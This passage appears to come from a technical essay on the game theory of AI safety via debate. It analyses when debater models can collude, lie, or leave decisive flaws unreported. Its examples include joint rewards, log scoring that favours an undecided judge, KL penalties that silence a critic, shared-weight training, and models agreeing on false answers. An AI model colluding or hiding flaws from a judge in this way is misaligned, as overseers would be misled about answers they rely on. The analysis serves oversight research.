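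Each fixed deviation from this arrangement loses at least 0.05. Anagnostides and colleagues call a CCE *strong* if every fixed deviation strictly loses, and suggest that strong CCEs are arguably more likely to occur because they are self-enforcing. However, common learning algorithms cannot reach the dishonest arrangement.

A debater that learns by *multiplicative weights* gives each strategy a weight that grows exponentially with the total reward it would have earned so far, and plays strategies in proportion to their weights. Whatever the opponent does, honest writing would have earned 0.1 more in every round than dishonest writing in the same language, technical or plain. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio of honest to dishonest weight therefore grows by a factor of e^0.01 per round. After 500 rounds, honesty is e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely as dishonesty in either language, so the debater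 lies less than 1% of the time.

Other results support this conclusion. Gibson proves that a class of algorithms stops playing any strictly dominated strategy after finitely many rounds. The class includes regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell's rule for choosing strategies in proportion to regret. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely play a strategy whose past rewards are well below another's. If two such learners converge, the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) they reach contains no strategy that is even weakly dominated against what the opponent actually plays.

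So learners with low regret can end up in the dishonest arrangement, but low regret alone doesn't imply that they will. This reassurance is limited because these algorithms use what every strategy would have earned, while a debater trained by reinforcement learning finds out only what the strategies it tries earn. The reassurance also applies only to dominated strategies. In Kovařík's example, silence is the better choice for the debater, so a good learner will find it.

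Ordinary learners can also end up with correlated play that isn't dominated. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the rules of Leduc poker, a simplified benchmark game, so that the payoffs no longer summed to zero. Existing regret-minimizing algorithms then stopped converging reliably to Nash equilibria. On another family of games, these algorithms overwhelmingly ended up with correlated play. Sychrovský and colleagues therefore trained the learning rule to keep the players' strategies as independent as possible. The trained rule still has low regret and came significantly closer to Nash equilibria in the modified poker game.

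### How far a joint term can move play

A small joint term can do only limited damage. Let the proposer's reward be r + s₁ and the critic's 1 − r + s₂, where the shaping terms s₁ and s₂ may depend in any way on both debaters' plans. Let Δ₁ be the most the proposer can change s₁ by switching plans while the critic's plan stays the same, and define Δ₂ the same way for the critic. Suppose training ends in an ε-CCE of the actual game, with marginals x and y and an average judge reward of R for the proposer.

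If the proposer switches to a fixed plan a′, its total reward rises by at most ε. The switch may cost it up to Δ₁ in shaping reward, so its judge reward could rise by up to ε + Δ₁:

r(a′, y) ≤ R + Δ₁ + ε for every a′.

The same reasoning for the critic gives

r(x, b′) ≥ R − Δ₂ − ε for every b′.

The value v of the judge-reward game is therefore at most R + Δ₁ + ε, and x guarantees the proposer at least R − Δ₂ − ε. Subtracting one from the other shows that

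x guarantees at least v − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + 2ε).

The critic's marginal falls short of the critic's best guarantee by at most the same amount. If the debaters play their marginals independently, neither can gain more than that amount in judge reward by switching strategies.

With no shaping terms, this reduces to MacQueen's result that an ε-CCE gives a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright's rule for games close to a constant-sum game also follows, because payoffs that move by at most δ in either direction have a range of 2δ each. Gibson proves a related bound for the actual game. If the two payoffs always sum to within δ of zero and neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium. Gibson wanted partly to explain why poker programs trained on slightly altered payoffs, which made them play more aggressively, could beat top professionals at the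 real game.

For debate, the bound limits how often false answers get through. In the earlier example, where the chance of catching a false answer was 0.95, average regrets of 0.02 and 0.03 kept false answers to at most 5.3%. If each debater can also affect its own shaping term by up to 0.05, the limit rises to (0.05 + 0.10)/0.95, or about 15.8%.

The bound is often loose. In the example with two languages, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.3, so the bound allows a shortfall of 0.6, but the actual shortfall is 0.1. Nobody can improve the bound much without further assumptions, because some cases come close to it. With a hundred styles and the same bonus, η can be as high as 0.297. An honest proposer would then get a judge reward of 0.797 against the lying critic, while the lying proposer can guarantee itself only 0.203. The gap is 0.594, just under the 0.6 that the bound allows.

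A large penalty makes the bound useless. For example, the format penalty that Kenton and colleagues use can lower a debater's reward by 2, though competent debaters never incur it.

### When only one outcome survives

In some games outside the zero-sum class, coordination can't add anything because only one CCE exists. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg give an exact test for when one particular pair of plans, say (a\*, b\*), is the only CCE. For any other pair (a, b), work out what each debater would gain by switching alone to its target plan:

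G₁(a, b) = u(a\*, b) − u(a, b) for the proposer, and

G₂(a, b) = w(a, b\*) − w(a, b) for the critic.

The target pair is the only CCE exactly when some positive weights k₁ and k₂ make k₁G₁ + k₂G₂ positive at every other pair.

The test is sufficient because if the debaters sometimes play anything other than the target pair, the weighted gain is positive on average. At least one debater would then gain on average by always playing its target plan, so the arrangement isn't a CCE.

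Suppose there is no choice of language and both debaters get the bonus γ whenever both lie, perhaps because two liars can make their statements fit together more smoothly. The target is honesty from both. If both lie, each gains η − γ by switching to honesty. If only one lies, the liar gains η by switching, and the honest debater is already at the target. The test therefore succeeds whenever γ is less than η. For example, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, no CCE puts any probability on lying. Once γ exceeds η, mutual lying is a Nash equilibrium.

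The language bonus is more dangerous, since at γ = 0.05 it allowed lying in a quarter of debates. The difference is that honest debaters can match equally well in plain or technical language. When both write plainly and honestly, each would lose by switching alone to technical language, so the test fails for the technical pair. It fails for the plain pair for the same reason. The debaters can therefore still coordinate on which language to use.

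A developer can fix this by prescribing a language. If both debaters get the bonus only when both write plainly, honest plain writing never earns less than any alternative and always earns more than lying, so every coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is honest. The developer can also reward each debater separately for writing plainly. Honest plain writing is then strictly dominant, and the only CCE is for both debaters to write honestly and plainly.

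Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also show that a two-player contest has a unique CCE whenever it has a pure equilibrium in which any player who deviates does strictly worse. In these contests, the players compete for shares of a prize, and each has a penalty for its own effort deducted from its share. A debate that penalizes each debater for the reasoning it does has the same form. In the best-known version, the prize is worth 1, each player's share is its effort divided by the total effort, and the penalty equals the effort. Both players put in ¼ at equilibrium and earn ½ − ¼ = ¼. If both cut their effort to 0.1, each would earn 0.4, but no CCE supports this, so debaters in such a contest can't agree to reduce their effort and split the reward.

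A unique pure CCE also survives small changes to the payoffs, including small joint terms. But Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a CCE can be unique only if it is pure, or if exactly two players mix over two strategies each, as in matching pennies. So a debate in which good play means mixing over three or more plans always has more than one CCE.

### Scoring the judge's confidence

A joint term can enter without anyone adding a bonus, through the formula that turns a verdict into a reward. Suppose the judge reports a probability p that the proposer is right. Paying the proposer p and the critic 1 − p gives a constant sum. A developer might instead pay log p and log(1 − p), a common way to score probability forecasts. These add up to

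log p + log(1 − p) = log[p(1 − p)],

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls without limit as the judge becomes certain. Both debaters now benefit from an undecided judge.

For example, suppose that a calculation would settle the question, but neither debater knows how it will come out. If either of them brings it up, the judge will move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If neither does, the judge stays at 0.5. With natural logarithms, silence earns each debater log 0.5 = −0.69, while the calculation earns each of them on average

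½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1 = −1.20.

So both debaters leave the calculation out, and the judge learns nothing. If the reward were p, both would average 0.5 whether or not they mentioned it. Under logarithmic scoring, a debater brings up the calculation only if it is at least 73% sure of a favourable result, compared with 50% when the reward is p.

The *logit*, log[p/(1 − p)], avoids this problem. The critic's logit is the negative of the proposer's, so their rewards always add up to zero.

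| Proposer's reward | Sum at p = 0.5 | Sum at p = 0.9 | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | none |
| log p | −1.39 | −2.41 | an undecided judge |
| log[p/(1 − p)] | 0 | 0 | none |

The theorem about marginals applies to logit rewards, but they define a different game from the one with p as the reward. The logit rises steeply as p approaches 1, so a proposer would prefer an even gamble between p = 0.99 and p = 0.3 to a certain p = 0.7. The gamble raises the average reward from 0.85 to 1.87, although it lowers the average p to 0.645. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried all three rewards in training.

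If a debate can end in a draw, the sum of the two debaters' rewards stays constant only if a draw is worth the average of a win and a loss. If a draw is worth more than this, both debaters gain from debates that settle nothing. Football leagues make a draw worth less than the average. They award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so the two teams get 2 points between them from a draw and 3 from a decisive match. Under this scoring, two evenly matched debaters who would otherwise always draw could take turns losing on purpose and average 1.5 points each instead of 1.

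This deal would not last, however, because a debater that tries to win every time draws when it was supposed to lose and wins when its opponent loses on purpose, for an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. A shared surplus makes collusion possible, but each debater must also earn at least as much by colluding as by playing its best fixed strategy. Staying silent about the calculation under logarithmic scoring meets this condition, because a debater that brings it up lowers its own reward too.

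### The case for giving up the constant sum

Constant-sum rewards also have drawbacks. A debater that has said something false gains nothing by admitting it, so it keeps arguing as long as it has some chance of winning. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes a scoring rule that would make it concede. One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0, and points add up over the debate.

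The 2-point penalty keeps a debater from lying in the hope of having the last word. Let p be the probability that the debate ends after any given turn. A false rebuttal that convinces the judge earns 1 point at once, but if the debate goes on, the opponent exposes it. With a penalty of 1 point, lying would earn on average 1 − (1 − p) = p, so it would always pay. With a penalty of 2, it earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

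which is negative whenever the debate is more likely than not to continue. If p is 0.1, the average changes from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 0.8. Honesty is then an equilibrium, on the assumption that every bad argument has a convincing refutation.

But each successful refutation also lowers the pair's total by 1. If two debaters each refute the other once, both end up with −1 instead of the 0 they would get by letting everything pass. Demski acknowledges that the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma if a debater can always find a rebuttal, true or not, that convinces the judge. A debater that sees a real flaw earns 1 point for reporting it, but then loses 2 if the opponent persuades the judge to reject the report. It does better to stay silent if it thinks the chance of that is above one half.

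Demski reads Kovařík's argument as mainly an objection to penalties for unclear debates, but accepts that it applies to this scoring rule outside the honest equilibrium. After a discussion with another researcher, Demski also conceded that if dishonest debaters can go on arguing forever, a human judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under either scoring rule. Demski now says the post offers little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring.

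Demski's rule still has one advantage, which is that both debaters can be honest at once. In a zero-sum debate between two answers, one side usually has to defend the worse one. If researchers had a reliable way to detect lying inside a model, they could therefore penalise lying under Demski's rule without stopping the game.

Under constant-sum rewards, a critic also gains from attacking correct answers whenever the attack has some chance of working. Suppose the judge gives a correct proof 0.9 without an objection and 0.6 after a baseless one. The critic gains 0.3 by making the baseless objection. A penalty of 0.5 for objecting to a correct answer turns this gain into a loss of 0.2. The penalty depends on both the proposer's answer and the critic's response, so it is a joint term and the reward sum fails the test for separability. It still favours honesty, as long as the critic can tell correct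 answers from flawed ones.

The fine can also keep an unsure critic from pointing out real flaws. Suppose the critic thinks a flaw is real with probability q, and that it gains 0.7 for exposing a real flaw, as with the division by zero in line 12, and loses a net 0.2 for a false objection. It objects only if 0.7q exceeds 0.2(1 − q), so it keeps quiet about any flaw it thinks less than 22% likely. Doubling the fine to 1 raises the net loss to 0.7 and the threshold to 50%.

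Someone also has to determine which objections were baseless. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, uses the correct labels to do this. Its critic gives each proposed answer a score s, and earns s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. The critic therefore earns at most 0 for a right answer, and less if it marks the answer down. Debate is meant for questions without such labels. If the judge decides instead, the critic also loses reward for true objections that the judge fails to understand. Kenton and colleagues tried prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, while leaving its reward at 1 − r.

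A more radical alternative is to let the models cooperate, as in Lechner and colleagues' theoretical model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation on 620 expert-level multiple-choice cases where two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer.

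Weaker judge models chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after collaboration and 49.2% after debate, which is no better than picking one of the two models at random. They were right 57.0% of the time when the two models wrote their arguments independently. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. It helped the weakest judges most. In a further comparison, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

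In the protocols that Jiang and colleagues tested, the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so nearly all of its mistakes came from models agreeing on something false. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap* and ask for safeguards against collusive errors. The result counts against debate with untrained models, but it is weak evidence about collusion, because they didn't train any models on these protocols and they assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably.

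Training could make false agreement a much worse problem. If both models received a reward of 1 when the judge accepted their shared answer, and 0 when they failed to agree, a false answer that the judge accepted would earn them as much as a true one. A model that could produce the right answer would lose its reward if it were the only one to give it, so agreeing on the false answer would be a Nash equilibrium.

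## KL penalties toward a reference model

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually charge it for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, often the version that training started from. The size of this KL penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. If a debater writes text a with probability x(a) and the reference model writes it with probability ρ(a), the divergence is

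KL(x‖ρ) = Σ over a of x(a) ln[ x(a)/ρ(a) ],

and the debater pays τ times this number, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose the reference model objects to a certain proof 10% of the time, and the trained critic objects 90% of the time in the same sort of words. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76, and at τ = 0.05 the critic pays 0.088.

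The penalty's main purpose is to keep the model being trained from producing text that the reward source scores unreliably. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that a learned model of human preferences is accurate near the text it learned from but often performs poorly elsewhere. A judge model in a debate has the same weakness, so a developer has reason to keep the debaters close to ordinary arguments.

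### A single exchange

Suppose that each debater writes one text without seeing the other's. The proposer uses policy x and the critic uses policy y, and their reference distributions are ρ and σ. Their average rewards are

r(x, y) − τ KL(x‖ρ) for the proposer and 1 − r(x, y) − τ KL(y‖σ) for the critic.

These no longer add up to a constant, but the sum is separable, because each penalty depends on one debater's policy alone. Crediting each debater with the other's penalty, as with length charges, gives the proposer

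F(x, y) = r(x, y) − τ KL(x‖ρ) + τ KL(y‖σ)

and the critic 1 − F(x, y). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same objective for a game in which two models answer a prompt and a preference model picks the better answer.

A length penalty depends only on the text, but the KL penalty for writing a is τ ln[x(a)/ρ(a)], which also depends on x(a), the probability that the debater's policy writes a. So a strategy here has to be a whole policy, and a CCE is a joint distribution over pairs of policies. This fits training well, since each debater has one policy after each update.

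The judge reward is linear in each policy. The divergence is strictly convex, so the average of two different policies has a lower divergence than the two policies do on average. F is therefore strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y. A debater that keeps changing its policy incurs a larger average KL penalty than one that always plays the average of those policies.

### Why only one equilibrium is left

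This extra cost rules out correlated play altogether. Let μ be any CCE, let F̄ be the average of F under μ, and let x̄ and ȳ be the debaters' average policies. Neither debater gains by switching to its own average policy, so

F̄ ≥ E[ F(x̄, y) ] and F̄ ≤ E[ F(x, ȳ) ].

Since F is convex in y, the average of F(x̄, y) is at least F(x̄, ȳ). Since F is concave in x, the average of F(x, ȳ) is at most F(x̄, ȳ). Together these give

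F(x̄, ȳ) ≤ E[ F(x̄, y) ] ≤ F̄ ≤ E[ F(x, ȳ) ] ≤ F(x̄, ȳ).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it must be an equality. Because the curvature is strict, the first inequality can be an equality only if the critic's policy never varies, and the last only if the proposer's never does. Every CCE is therefore a single pair of policies. There can't be two such pairs, because playing each half the time would also be a CCE, and its policies would vary. Munos and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, so there is exactly one.

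If only the proposer pays a KL penalty, the same argument fixes the proposer's policy but lets the critic's vary.

The KL penalty raises the average regret of the rock-paper-scissors players who cycle through the throws in step, which was zero without it. If the reference policy makes each throw a third of the time, a player who is certain to throw rock in one round and paper in the next has a divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in every round. At τ = 0.05, this reduces the player's reward by 0.055 per round. Mixing evenly in every round would incur no penalty and still earn ½ on average, so each player now has an average regret of 0.055.

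When some regret remains, the same chain limits how much the policies can vary. Averaging a set of policies lowers their divergence from the reference by exactly E[KL(x‖x̄)]. If we keep track of this amount and write α and β for the average regrets, we get

E[ KL(x‖x̄) ] + E[ KL(y‖ȳ) ] ≤ (α + β)/τ.

If the regrets are 0.02 and 0.03 and τ = 0.05, the two divergences sum to at most 1. For the players who cycle in step, the divergences sum to 2.2, so their arrangement is impossible with regrets this low.

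The earlier rule that a debate has several CCEs whenever good play means mixing over three or more plans is for games with finitely many strategies, so it doesn't conflict with this result. Here the equilibrium policy can spread probability over millions of texts and still count as one strategy. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg discuss a wider class of games with a unique CCE, called *strictly socially concave* games. In these games, a weighted sum of the payoffs is strictly concave and each player's payoff is convex in the other players' choices. The penalised exchange belongs to this class.

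Curvature in a player's own choices doesn't guarantee a unique coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) points out that some *potential games*, in which one function tracks every player's gain from switching, have several CCEs even though that function is strictly concave.

A KL penalty doesn't always neutralise a joint bonus either. In the earlier example, two debaters always lied and switched together between technical and plain language, and each earned 0.80. With a KL penalty at τ = 0.05 and a reference model that produces the four kinds of text equally often, each debater loses 0.05 × ln 4 = 0.069 and keeps 0.731. The best fixed policy is honest 88% of the time and uses both languages equally. It earns 0.722 after its penalty, so the arrangement is still a CCE. At τ = 0.06 the arrangement is no longer a CCE, because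 it earns each debater 0.717 and the best fixed policy earns 0.719.

### Convergence of the final policy

Without a penalty, two debaters that follow their own gradients in matching pennies spiral away from the minimax pair. A KL penalty counteracts this. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) study *magnetic mirror descent* in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. Each update maximises reward minus a penalty for distance from a fixed policy, the "magnet", and another for distance from the previous policy. If both players of a zero-sum game use this method with a small enough step size, their current policies approach the penalised equilibrium exponentially fast.

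With judge rewards between 0 and 1 and the largest step size the theorem allows, each update divides the remaining divergence by 1 + τ². The divergence halves about every 280 updates at τ = 0.05 and about every 28,000 at τ = 0.005.

This analysis assumes that the players know what every possible text would earn. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) relaxes this assumption by estimating the payoffs from a fixed set of data. Self-play on the estimated game then converges to that game's penalised equilibrium, again without averaging over old versions of the players.

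Munos and colleagues trained a language model to summarise text using a related method, in which the model's opponent is part of the way between its current policy and the reference. A larger model, PaLM 2, chose the summaries from one such run over those from ordinary self-play 59% of the time, and over those from a model trained only against the reference 84% of the time. They didn't tune the methods carefully, so the results are better evidence that such training is workable than of how the methods rank.

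### Arguments that the reference model would rarely make

The single equilibrium that survives isn't the equilibrium of the game with the judge reward alone. Let (x\*, y\*) be the penalised equilibrium and R the proposer's judge reward there. A proposer that always writes a has a divergence of ln(1/ρ(a)). It can't gain by switching to this policy, so

r(a, y\*) − τ ln(1/ρ(a)) ≤ R − τ KL(x\*‖ρ) ≤ R,

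and therefore

r(a, y\*) − R ≤ τ ln(1/ρ(a)).

The left side is how much more judge reward the proposer would get by always writing a. The same bound holds for the critic, with σ in place of ρ. If the reference model writes a with probability 10⁻⁹ and τ is 0.05, the bound is 0.05 × 20.7 ≈ 1.04, which guarantees nothing because judge rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A debater can switch to a whole set of texts, such as all the ways of pointing out the division by zero in line 12, rather than to one exact wording. If it chooses among them with the same relative probabilities as the reference model, its divergence is the logarithm of 1 over the probability of the whole set. The bound therefore depends on how often the reference model would make the point at all, so it can be useful even though any exact wording of a long text has a tiny probability.

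The equilibrium policy multiplies the reference probability of each text by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A text that earns g more than the alternatives therefore has its odds multiplied by e^(g/τ). Suppose the proposer submits the flawed proof, and the critic gets 0.8 for exposing the flaw in line 12 and 0.1 for staying silent. Then g = 0.7, and with τ = 0.05 the odds of exposing the flaw are multiplied by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

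| Reference model raises the flaw | Penalised critic raises it | Average judge reward the critic forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 99.9% | less than 0.001 |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 92% | 0.05 |
| 1 time in 1 million | 55% | 0.32 |
| 1 time in 10 million | 11% | 0.62 |
| 1 time in 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.70 |

In the last row, the critic almost never uses the decisive rebuttal available to it. Its regret is zero in total reward, which includes the KL penalty, but 0.70 in judge reward alone. A developer who measures regret in total reward will therefore find nothing wrong. The wrong answer passes as easily as if the critic had agreed to keep quiet, even though the debaters are not colluding.

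The penalty can also make a debater exploitable by opponents that aren't penalized. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) gives an example in matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. With a penalty strength of 0.2 and a reference policy that chooses heads 99.9% of the time, the first player chooses heads 89.6% of the time at equilibrium and the second 26.3%. Without the penalty, each would choose heads half the time. An unpenalized opponent could beat the first player in 89.6% of rounds by always choosing tails.

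Lowering τ reduces the loss but slows convergence. Cutting τ to 0.005 lowers the bound for a one-in-a-billion argument from 1.04 to 0.10 and requires about a hundred times as many updates. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) found this trade-off in a simplified poker game. They got their best result by gradually lowering the penalty's strength from 1 to 0.05, and warned that training can diverge at low values.

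Another remedy is to move the reference. *Regularised Nash dynamics*, the method in both papers, trains to the penalised equilibrium, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. The 2020 paper proves that this converges to an equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability, and conjectures that the condition is unnecessary. The Stratego program DeepNash, which uses the method with a neural network, won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players. For magnetic mirror descent, *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known convergence results with a moving magnet, and notes that a fixed one leaves the players permanently exploitable to some degree.

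Stratego's rules decide who has won, so the program could not win by fooling a judge. In debate, the KL penalty is meant to keep the debaters to text that the judge can assess, and it no longer does this if the reference model keeps changing.

### Penalties that build up over several turns

In a real debate, the critic reads the proof before it replies. Its KL penalty then builds up over the positions that the debate actually reaches, where a position is the transcript so far. Write X(s) for the product of the probabilities of the proposer's texts leading to position s, and Y(s) for the same product over the critic's texts. The critic's total penalty is

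τ Σ over s of X(s) · Y(s) · KL( y(·|s) ‖ σ(·|s) ),

where s runs over the positions in which it is the critic's turn. The factor X(s) belongs to the proposer, so the penalty is no longer a function of the critic's policy alone, and separability can fail.

The choice between a plain and a tangled proof gives an example. Suppose the reference critic explains the flaw in the plain proof half the time, but the flaw in the tangled proof only once in a million. A critic that always explains the flaw pays 0.05 × ln 2 = 0.035 after the plain proof and 0.05 × ln 10⁶ = 0.691 after the tangled one. A critic that follows the reference pays nothing in either case. The proposer's own penalties cancel in the test with four match-ups, which gives

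0.965 − 0.309 − 1 + 1 = 0.656

instead of zero.

As with the charge per word, the proposer can exploit this. Against a critic that responds optimally, it gets a judge reward of about 0.2 for the plain flawed proof. On the tangled proof, the critic explains the flaw only 55% of the time, so the proposer gets 0.52, more than the 0.4 it would get for admitting that it has no proof. The penalty therefore gives the proposer an incentive to steer the debate toward arguments that would confuse the reference model.

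If the debaters take strict turns, there is still only one Nash equilibrium. A penalised debater has a single best policy at the last turn, which determines the best policy at the turn before, and so on back to the start. The penalised policies give every text some probability, so the debate can reach every position, which rules out equilibria that depend on threats at unreached positions. But the proof that excluded correlated play needs the zero-sum objective F, and crediting a debater with the other's penalty now changes the game, because a debater can influence the credit it receives.

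Perolat and colleagues therefore build the credit into the actual rewards. Whenever a debater writes a text, τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its own probability for that text to the reference model's is subtracted from its reward and added to its opponent's, so the rewards again add up to 1 in every debate. Perolat and colleagues prove that the changed game has a unique Nash equilibrium for every strength of the penalty.

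Here too, the only CCE is a single pair of policies. We can describe each policy by the probability that it produces each sequence of its own turns, given what the opponent writes. The critic's penalty is then linear in the proposer's policy and convex in the critic's own, while the proposer's penalty is linear in the critic's policy and convex in the proposer's own. This makes F concave in the proposer's policy and convex in the critic's, as before, so the same argument through the average policies applies. The convexity is strict only at positions that the opponent reaches with positive probability, which at a penalised equilibrium includes every position.

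*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) adds a convergence rate for games with several steps. Its bound on the final policy's error is inversely proportional to the number of updates and grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

Adding a debater's KL penalty to its opponent's reward makes tangling more attractive, as it did with length charges. After the tangled proof, the critic's best policy incurs a penalty of 0.34, which raises the proposer's total from 0.52 to 0.86.

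Perolat and colleagues also describe a version without this transfer, which divides the penalty at each position by the probability that the opponent's choices lead there. This cancels X(s) in the formula, so the critic's total penalty depends only on its own policy and the sum is separable again. They note that the transfer is easier to use with sampled games because it avoids dividing by these probabilities.

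For debate, the division has a worse drawback. If the proposer tangles its proof in one debate out of a hundred, the critic's penalty in those debates is a hundred times as strong, with an effective τ of 5. The 0.7 it could gain by exposing the flaw then multiplies its odds of doing so by only e^(0.7/5) ≈ 1.15, so it stays silent almost as often as the reference model. Any particular long text is far rarer than one in a hundred, so in practice the critic could not depart from the reference model at all.

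## One model playing both debaters

So far the proposer and the critic have been separate players, and each could change its policy while the other's stayed the same. In practice they are often the same model, as in the self-play that Irving and colleagues planned.

Kenton and colleagues train a single set of weights as both proposer and critic. The prompt tells the model whether to write a solution or a critique, and neither role sees the other's private reasoning. For each training question, they pick one turn at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the debate continues from each version to a verdict. The update raises the probability of the versions that earned higher rewards and treats the earlier turns as fixed. Each batch contains both proposer and critic turns, and both contribute gradients to the same weights.

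### Changing both roles at once

When the two debaters share weights, the judge still gives r to the proposer and 1 − r to the critic. But sharing weights can change which deviations training tests, and the theorem about marginals requires one debater to deviate while the other stays fixed.

Let r(θ₁, θ₂) be the proposer's average judge reward when the proposer runs on weights θ₁ and the critic on weights θ₂. Suppose a developer tests new weights θ′ by loading them into both roles and averaging the two rewards. The score is

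½[ r(θ′, θ′) + 1 − r(θ′, θ′) ] = ½,

whatever θ′ is. An honest model scores ½, and so does a model that submits flawed proofs as proposer and overlooks them as critic. Every training run has zero regret by this measure, so low regret says nothing about how the debaters play.

*Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves a version of this for symmetric games, where both players have the same options and payoffs. If a gradient includes the effect of changing both players' weights together, it is proportional to the gradient of the sum of their rewards, so it is zero in a zero-sum game. The paper uses such updates to make agents cooperate with copies of themselves in games that aren't zero-sum. In a coin-collecting game, the trained agents earned 0.33 against their copies, compared with 0.34 for two agents that always cooperate.

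Scoring the new weights by the proposer's reward alone would be worse, because the highest-scoring weights would make the model persuasive as proposer and silent as critic.

A useful test keeps one copy fixed. The new weights θ′ play against the old weights θ, taking each role half the time, and score

½[ r(θ′, θ) + 1 − r(θ, θ′) ].

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single learner can reach minimax play by playing against itself. In their game, a preference model compares two responses from the same policy. A no-regret algorithm plays against its own current version, which they treat as fixed when calculating regret. The average of all its versions is then an approximate minimax strategy, with an error of at most twice the average regret.

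The same works for a proposer and a critic. A model that plays itself earns ½ on average over the two roles. Let ρ be its average regret against its own past versions, and let x and y be its average policies as proposer and critic. For any proposer plan a′ and critic plan b′,

½[ r(a′, y) + 1 − r(x, b′) ] ≤ ½ + ρ, and therefore r(a′, y) − r(x, b′) ≤ 2ρ.

For the best a′ and b′, the left side is the duality gap, which equals the sum of the two debaters' average regrets. If ρ is 0.025, neither debater can gain more than 0.05 by switching from its average policy while the other keeps playing its own.

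This assumes that some setting of the weights makes the model follow plan a′ as proposer and plan b′ as critic. If the weights can't separate the two roles, the model can have zero regret compared with every other setting of its weights, even though its critic could get much more reward by following a different plan.

### Adding the two updates

Kenton and colleagues' method tests the right kind of change, because each gradient concerns one role's turn. But the gradients of two opposed roles can partly cancel when they are added.

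Suppose the rewards are r + f for the proposer and 1 − r + f for the critic, where f is a joint term, something the debaters can raise by matching their play. Write ∇₁ for the gradient with respect to the weights as the proposer uses them, and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to the same weights as the critic uses them. Proposer turns contribute ∇₁r + ∇₁f, and critic turns contribute −∇₂r + ∇₂f. The shared weights therefore move along

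∇₁r − ∇₂r + (∇₁f + ∇₂f).

The bracket is the full gradient of f, which measures the effect of changing both roles together. The judge reward enters only as a difference between the roles, so it contributes no gradient for a change in the weights that affects the judge equally through either role. The joint term still contributes gradient through both roles.

In an invented example, raising a single parameter e makes the model endorse the proposal more strongly, so it states its answer more confidently as proposer and objects less as critic. Raising e by one unit raises r by 0.2 through each role, which helps the proposer and hurts the critic. The developer also adds a small bonus to both debaters' rewards when the debate ends in agreement. The same increase in e raises this bonus by 0.01, half of it through each role.

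| Effect of raising e | Proposer turns | Critic turns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reward | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Joint term | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.01 |
| Total | +0.205 | −0.195 | +0.01 |

Training raises e, so the critic objects less, even though objecting more would raise its own reward. A critic with its own weights would follow its own gradient of −0.195 and object more. The bonus is a twentieth of the size of either judge-reward term, but it determines the direction of training because those two terms cancel.

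The cancellation is exact only when the two effects are equal. If the critic's endorsement raised r by 0.25, the judge reward would contribute −0.05, and a joint term of 0.01 couldn't reverse it.

The mix of trained turns also affects e. In Kenton and colleagues' longer debates, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, and training picks each of the three turns equally often, so two thirds of the trained turns belong to the proposer. If endorsing helps the proposer as much in the rebuttal as in the solution, the judge reward pushes e up by ⅔ × 0.2 − ⅓ × 0.2 ≈ 0.07 per trained turn, even without a joint term.

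### Why role prompts help

A real model can read in its prompt which role it has, so it can learn to endorse as proposer and object as critic. To include this in the example, add a parameter d that raises endorsement by κ in the proposer role and lowers it by κ in the critic role. Both roles now gain judge reward when d rises, so the two terms add up to 0.4κ. The two halves of the joint term cancel instead. With step size s, one update of both parameters changes

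the proposer's endorsement by s(0.01 + 0.4κ²), and

the critic's endorsement by s(0.01 − 0.4κ²).

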